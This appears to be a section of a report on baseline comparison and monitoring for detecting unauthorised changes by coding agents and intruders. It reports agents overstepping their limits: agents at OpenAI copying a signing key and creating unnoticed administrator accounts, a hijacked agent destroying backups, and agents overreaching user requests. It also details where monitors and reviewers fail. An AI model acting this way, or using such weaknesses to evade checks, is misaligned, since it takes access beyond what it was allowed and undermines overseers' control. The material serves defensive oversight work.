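Tripwire, a program for Unix machines released in November 1992, made the method popular. Before then, administrators kept checklists of their files, but an intruder with full rights could alter the checklists too. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) describes how the program improved on these checklists. The administrator names the folders to watch and the kinds of change to ignore. For example, a log file may grow, but a change in its ownership should raise an alarm. Tripwire then records the attributes and hashes of every file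 in those folders, and later reports any change that the administrator hasn't told it to ignore.

Kim and Spafford wanted short reports because they thought an administrator who received three hundred lines a day from each machine would never read them. By 1994 thousands of sites used the program. At least seven had caught intruders with it, and dozens had detected changes made by their own staff. Some administrators found hundreds of altered programs and then learned that a co-worker had changed them without telling anyone.

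Seven intrusions is a small number for thousands of sites. Kim and Spafford thought the most likely reason was that people who install such a tool are already careful. But some sites may have installed it too late. At one site, the machine that administrators had trusted as their "safe baseline" turned out to be the first one the intruder had attacked.

### Containers, cloud services and repositories

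Modern tools record more than files. *Fingerprinting of Machines in Critical Systems for Integrity Monitoring and Verification*, a 2024 paper, includes installed programs, network settings and hardware in the baseline, and recommends scheduling checks according to how critical each system is. Software that watches file events as they happen can report a change before the next scheduled check.

A container's image serves as a baseline, and the writable layer holds every file that differs from it. Almost any new file is suspicious in a container that runs a finished program, but a coding agent routinely creates new files when it installs packages and builds code. For an agent's container, the comparison is more useful if it concentrates on the folders for scheduled jobs and services, which few coding tasks need.

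For cloud services, many engineers write the intended setup in files, a practice known as infrastructure as code. Tools such as Terraform compare those files with what is running. The two often differ, which is known as drift. *RIVA* (2026) traces some differences to faults that leave a new resource missing some settings without producing an error message, and others to emergency repairs or automatic scaling. Engineers at a major cloud provider gave similar reasons in interviews for *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025). They made an urgent fix, tried a faster setting or added a temporary dashboard, then never updated the files. According to industry data cited in *Demo* (2026), which presents a tool called tfdrift, two-thirds of organisations find measurable drift every week.

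Repositories and package servers are easier to compare, because their important settings are short lists of administrators, plugins, registered runners and protected branches. These lists change so rarely that a person can review every difference. Even CI workflows change slowly enough for this. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found that about 7 percent of workflow files change each week, so a company with 100 of them would have about seven changed files a week to review.

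### What the comparison depends on

The baseline has to predate any compromise. This is easier with a coding agent than with an unknown intruder, because the build system can record a container's baseline along with the image, before an agent has run in it. The home folder is harder, since agents have been writing to it from their first session. A company that starts checking the home folder after agents have used it should build the baseline from settings that a person has read, not from whatever is on the disk.

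Files change for good reasons, so somebody has to keep updating the baseline. If they accept a harmful change by mistake, it becomes part of the baseline and later comparisons won't report it. Kim and Spafford held back an easy update function for Tripwire for several months, partly because they feared it would make administrators careless about storing the baseline. Users later considered it one of the program's most important features.

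The agent must also be unable to write to the record. Kim and Spafford suggested keeping it on read-only media, such as a locked floppy disk. A company today could keep it on a separate server that the agent has no credentials for, and run the comparison from there. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same principle with backups. A hijacked agent destroyed the copies that its own account could reach but failed to destroy those in protected storage.

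A comparison covers only the places somebody has listed, and some kinds of access don't change any settings. When agents at OpenAI copied the package server's signing key, for instance, the server's configuration stayed the same. Replacing keys regularly protects against this kind of access, which comparing settings can't detect.

Finally, someone has to judge each difference and have the authority to act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders received an alert and investigated it, but let the run continue.

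### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Security companies measure detection by dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences.

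Just over half of the victims noticed the intrusion themselves, compared with 43 percent in 2024. The rest heard about it from someone else:

| Who told the victim | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

According to a summary on longform.social, victims that discovered an intrusion themselves did so after a median of nine days, while those told by outsiders learned of it after a median of 25 days. These figures exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true medians are probably longer.

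The administrator accounts that agents created on OpenAI's package server also went unnoticed for nine days, until an outage led responders to them. This is only one case, but it suggests that companies shouldn't expect to notice an agent's foothold much faster than an intruder's unless they look for it.

Intruders last longest on equipment that can't run ordinary monitoring software, such as network devices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) mentions a backdoor that stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Comparing the configuration with a trusted baseline can still show that a setting has changed after the logs from that time are gone, although it can't show who changed it.

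### False alarms on an agent's own files

Chen and colleagues measured how well existing tools protect the files that a coding agent both reads and updates, such as its notes, instructions and settings. They recorded 55 attacks on these files and 60 ordinary runs, including coding, research and system administration. The attacks assumed that an outsider had already hijacked the agent. A misaligned agent would have the same account and permissions as a hijacked one, so the results should apply to it fairly well.

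One of the tools was AIDE, a file-integrity checker similar to Tripwire. It flagged 52 of the 55 attacks. Because it could not tell legitimate changes from malicious ones, it also flagged 32 of the 60 ordinary runs, exactly those in which the agent had updated its own files.

Two more selective methods, both small statistical models, each raised only three false alarms in the 60 ordinary runs, but they could assess only 23 of the attacks, and the better model caught 15 of those. Detailed records of system activity always showed which file was altered and which program wrote it, in both attacks and harmless updates. These records are valuable to an investigator, but they don't show why the file was changed.

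The ordinary runs were designed to differ from one another and aren't a sample of real use, so a company shouldn't expect its own false-alarm rate to match theirs. False alarms are a known problem in other settings, too. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested detectors that learn the normal links between programs, files and network connections. Most of them raised many false alarms on a machine whose activity kept changing. About half of the false alarms from two of the detectors were for things they had seen in training, but only rarely. A developer's machine also changes constantly and has many rare events.

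### An illustration: what an alert is worth

Suppose people and agents at a company make 200 configuration changes a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A check flags 90 percent of the harmful changes and 2 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rate of harmful changes by agents.

Let h be the share of changes that are harmful, d the share of harmful changes that the check detects, and f the share of harmless changes that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alert is real is

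h·d / (h·d + (1−h)·f)

With these numbers, the check raises about 4 false alerts a day (200 × 0.9999 × 0.02) and 0.018 real alerts a day (200 × 0.0001 × 0.9). About 1 alert in 220 is therefore real, and a real one arrives about every eight weeks.

Reviewing four alerts a day, at ten minutes each, takes only 40 minutes. But the reviewer spends around 37 hours on harmless changes for every harmful one, and will be tempted to stop looking closely long before a harmful change appears.

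Better detection hardly helps, because even if the check caught every harmful change, only 1 alert in 201 would be real. Instead, reducing the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent helps far more, making 1 alert in 23 real. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reached the same conclusion in 2000 for a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of that network's alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

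### Forbidding some changes

A company can avoid much of this arithmetic by forbidding agents to change certain files at all. Any attempt to change them then breaks the rule, so nobody has to judge whether the change was reasonable.

Suppose the company protects a few files that agents almost never need to edit, such as the list of accepted SSH keys and the agent's own permission settings. Suppose also that half of all harmful changes would affect these files, and that an agent tries to edit one by mistake every ten days.

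| Policy | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful changes blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every change | 4.0 | 1 in 223 | 90% |
| Forbid changes to the sensitive files and ignore the rest | 0.11 | 1 in 11 | 50% |
| Forbid changes to the sensitive files and judge the rest | 4.1 | 1 in 217 | 95% |

The last policy looks hardly better than the first if all the alerts go into one queue. With two queues, staff can respond immediately to an attempt on a forbidden file and review the other alerts when they have time. Blocking also prevents a change that a comparison would detect only afterwards.

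The amount of work this creates for people depends heavily on which files agents are forbidden to edit. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied 8,031 pull requests by coding agents and found that CI configuration made up 3.25 percent of their changes. If the company in the illustration forbade those edits too, a person would have to make or approve six or seven a day, which is more than the false alarms it started with. That may be worthwhile where people already review every workflow change, but it wouldn't be for less important files.

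Notes are even less suitable for baseline comparison. Chen and colleagues found three Linux mechanisms that blocked all six kinds of tampering they tried on an agent's memory file, but each also blocked an update the operator had approved. They suggest sending approved updates through a separate trusted program, so that changing the file becomes a distinct decision instead of something any command can do.

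A company that can't forbid changes can rank them by their effect on security. The tfdrift tool does this for differences in cloud settings, using more than 60 fixed rules. In tests on Amazon's cloud, it reduced alerts by 73 percent and kept 94 percent of the security coverage. A similar reduction would leave the company in the illustration with about one false alarm a day.

### Scanning coding-agent configuration

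Comparing a configuration with a trusted baseline shows which settings have changed, but an unchanged setting may have been unsafe from the start. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) looked for such settings in September 2026 by scanning 3,171 public GitHub repositories that contained configuration for coding agents. Of these, 2,660 were working setups and 511 were collections of skills.

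They found at least one of three security exposures in 409 of the setups, or 15.4 percent:

- 9.8 percent started a tool server from a package without fixing its version, so the same settings could run different code next month.
- 3.8 percent had a skill that approved a broad range of tools in advance.
- 2.5 percent approved a broad range of commands in advance.

Of the setups that used tool servers, 24.5 percent left a version unpinned. The scan doesn't show who wrote these settings or whether they caused harm, and many were probably deliberate.

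Kapner and colleagues checked their scanner more thoroughly than most such studies do. A second program, written separately, confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could settle. But two programs can agree because they share a mistake. Both of these treated one kind of permission as dangerous when Claude Code's documentation showed that it wasn't, so the researchers had to remove 62 findings.

A model sorted the harder cases, which needed judgement about context, and one of the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The researcher agreed with the final labels on 93.3 percent of all 743 matched cases, but on only 70.7 percent of the 157 that had gone to the model, which is not far above chance. An experimental rule for detecting stolen credentials leaving a repository flagged six projects, and all six were false alarms.

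The researchers didn't check repositories that the scanner had marked as clean, so nobody knows how many exposures it missed. The sample also over-represents projects that advertise their agent tools.

Developers' private settings may well be looser. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that approved shell commands in advance, and that many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. If a company took its baseline from a machine with one of these broad rules, the comparison would accept those permissions and flag any change that tightened them.

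### Linking a change to the request behind it

As with scheduled jobs and services, whether a difference is suspicious depends on what the user asked for, so the company needs to know which session made each change. Coding agents don't record this reliably by themselves. According to the study of GitHub workflows, they leave only partial traces in a repository, if any.

In the example environment, linking most changes to the task that made them takes little extra work. Each container serves one task, so everything in its writable layer belongs to that task. The company can save a copy of the home folder after every session and compare it with the previous copy. If only one session uses the folder at a time, any difference must come from that session. Separate credentials for each task would let the company trace changes on the package server too.

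A reviewer can then compare each difference with the request. A change that matches no session deserves attention first, because either the records are incomplete or something is running that nobody started.

Vague requests will still leave room for doubt, and a person who has to interpret dozens of them a day will soon start guessing.

### Whether model-based reviewers help

Claude Code's automatic mode gives this judgement to a second model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. The default rules require it to block changes to the agent's own permissions and actions that establish persistence, such as adding SSH keys or scheduled jobs. Ordinary edits inside the project folder skip this review because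 Anthropic expects people to check them through version control.

The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The fourth step of configuration diffing is hard for models too.

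If those rates held for the 200 daily changes in the illustration, the company would get less than one false alarm a day, and about 1 alert in 49 would be real. That is much better than 1 in 223, although the reviewer would miss more harmful changes than the original check.

Human review of an agent's commands is a low standard for comparison. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent, and at some point a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Real developers may do better, since they work on their own projects and have more to lose. But Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, so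 they may not be reading them closely.

The reviewer does worse on harder tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, describes a test in which permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately similar. Automatic mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81 percent), but that count includes actions it allows without consulting the reviewer. Among the kinds of action the reviewer checks, it missed about 70 percent of the forbidden ones and wrongly blocked about 32 percent of the permitted ones. Everyday work is rarely so ambiguous, but vague requests are common, and the result shows that performance can fall sharply when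 the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may touch.

Models can also help people review alerts. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used them in a company to sort warnings from a program that searches code for bugs. The best method was right 93 to 94 percent of the time, and its explanations cut the time a person needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. The method could not find bugs that the original program had missed, and a model that sorts configuration alerts would have the same limit.

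Anthropic tuned its reviewer for overreach and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those, and it reports no case of a model pursuing a goal of its own in practice. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the reviewer would catch an agent that deliberately sought lasting access. Anthropic still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. A company could reasonably have a model review most differences from the baseline and have people review the few files and accounts that agents should not change.
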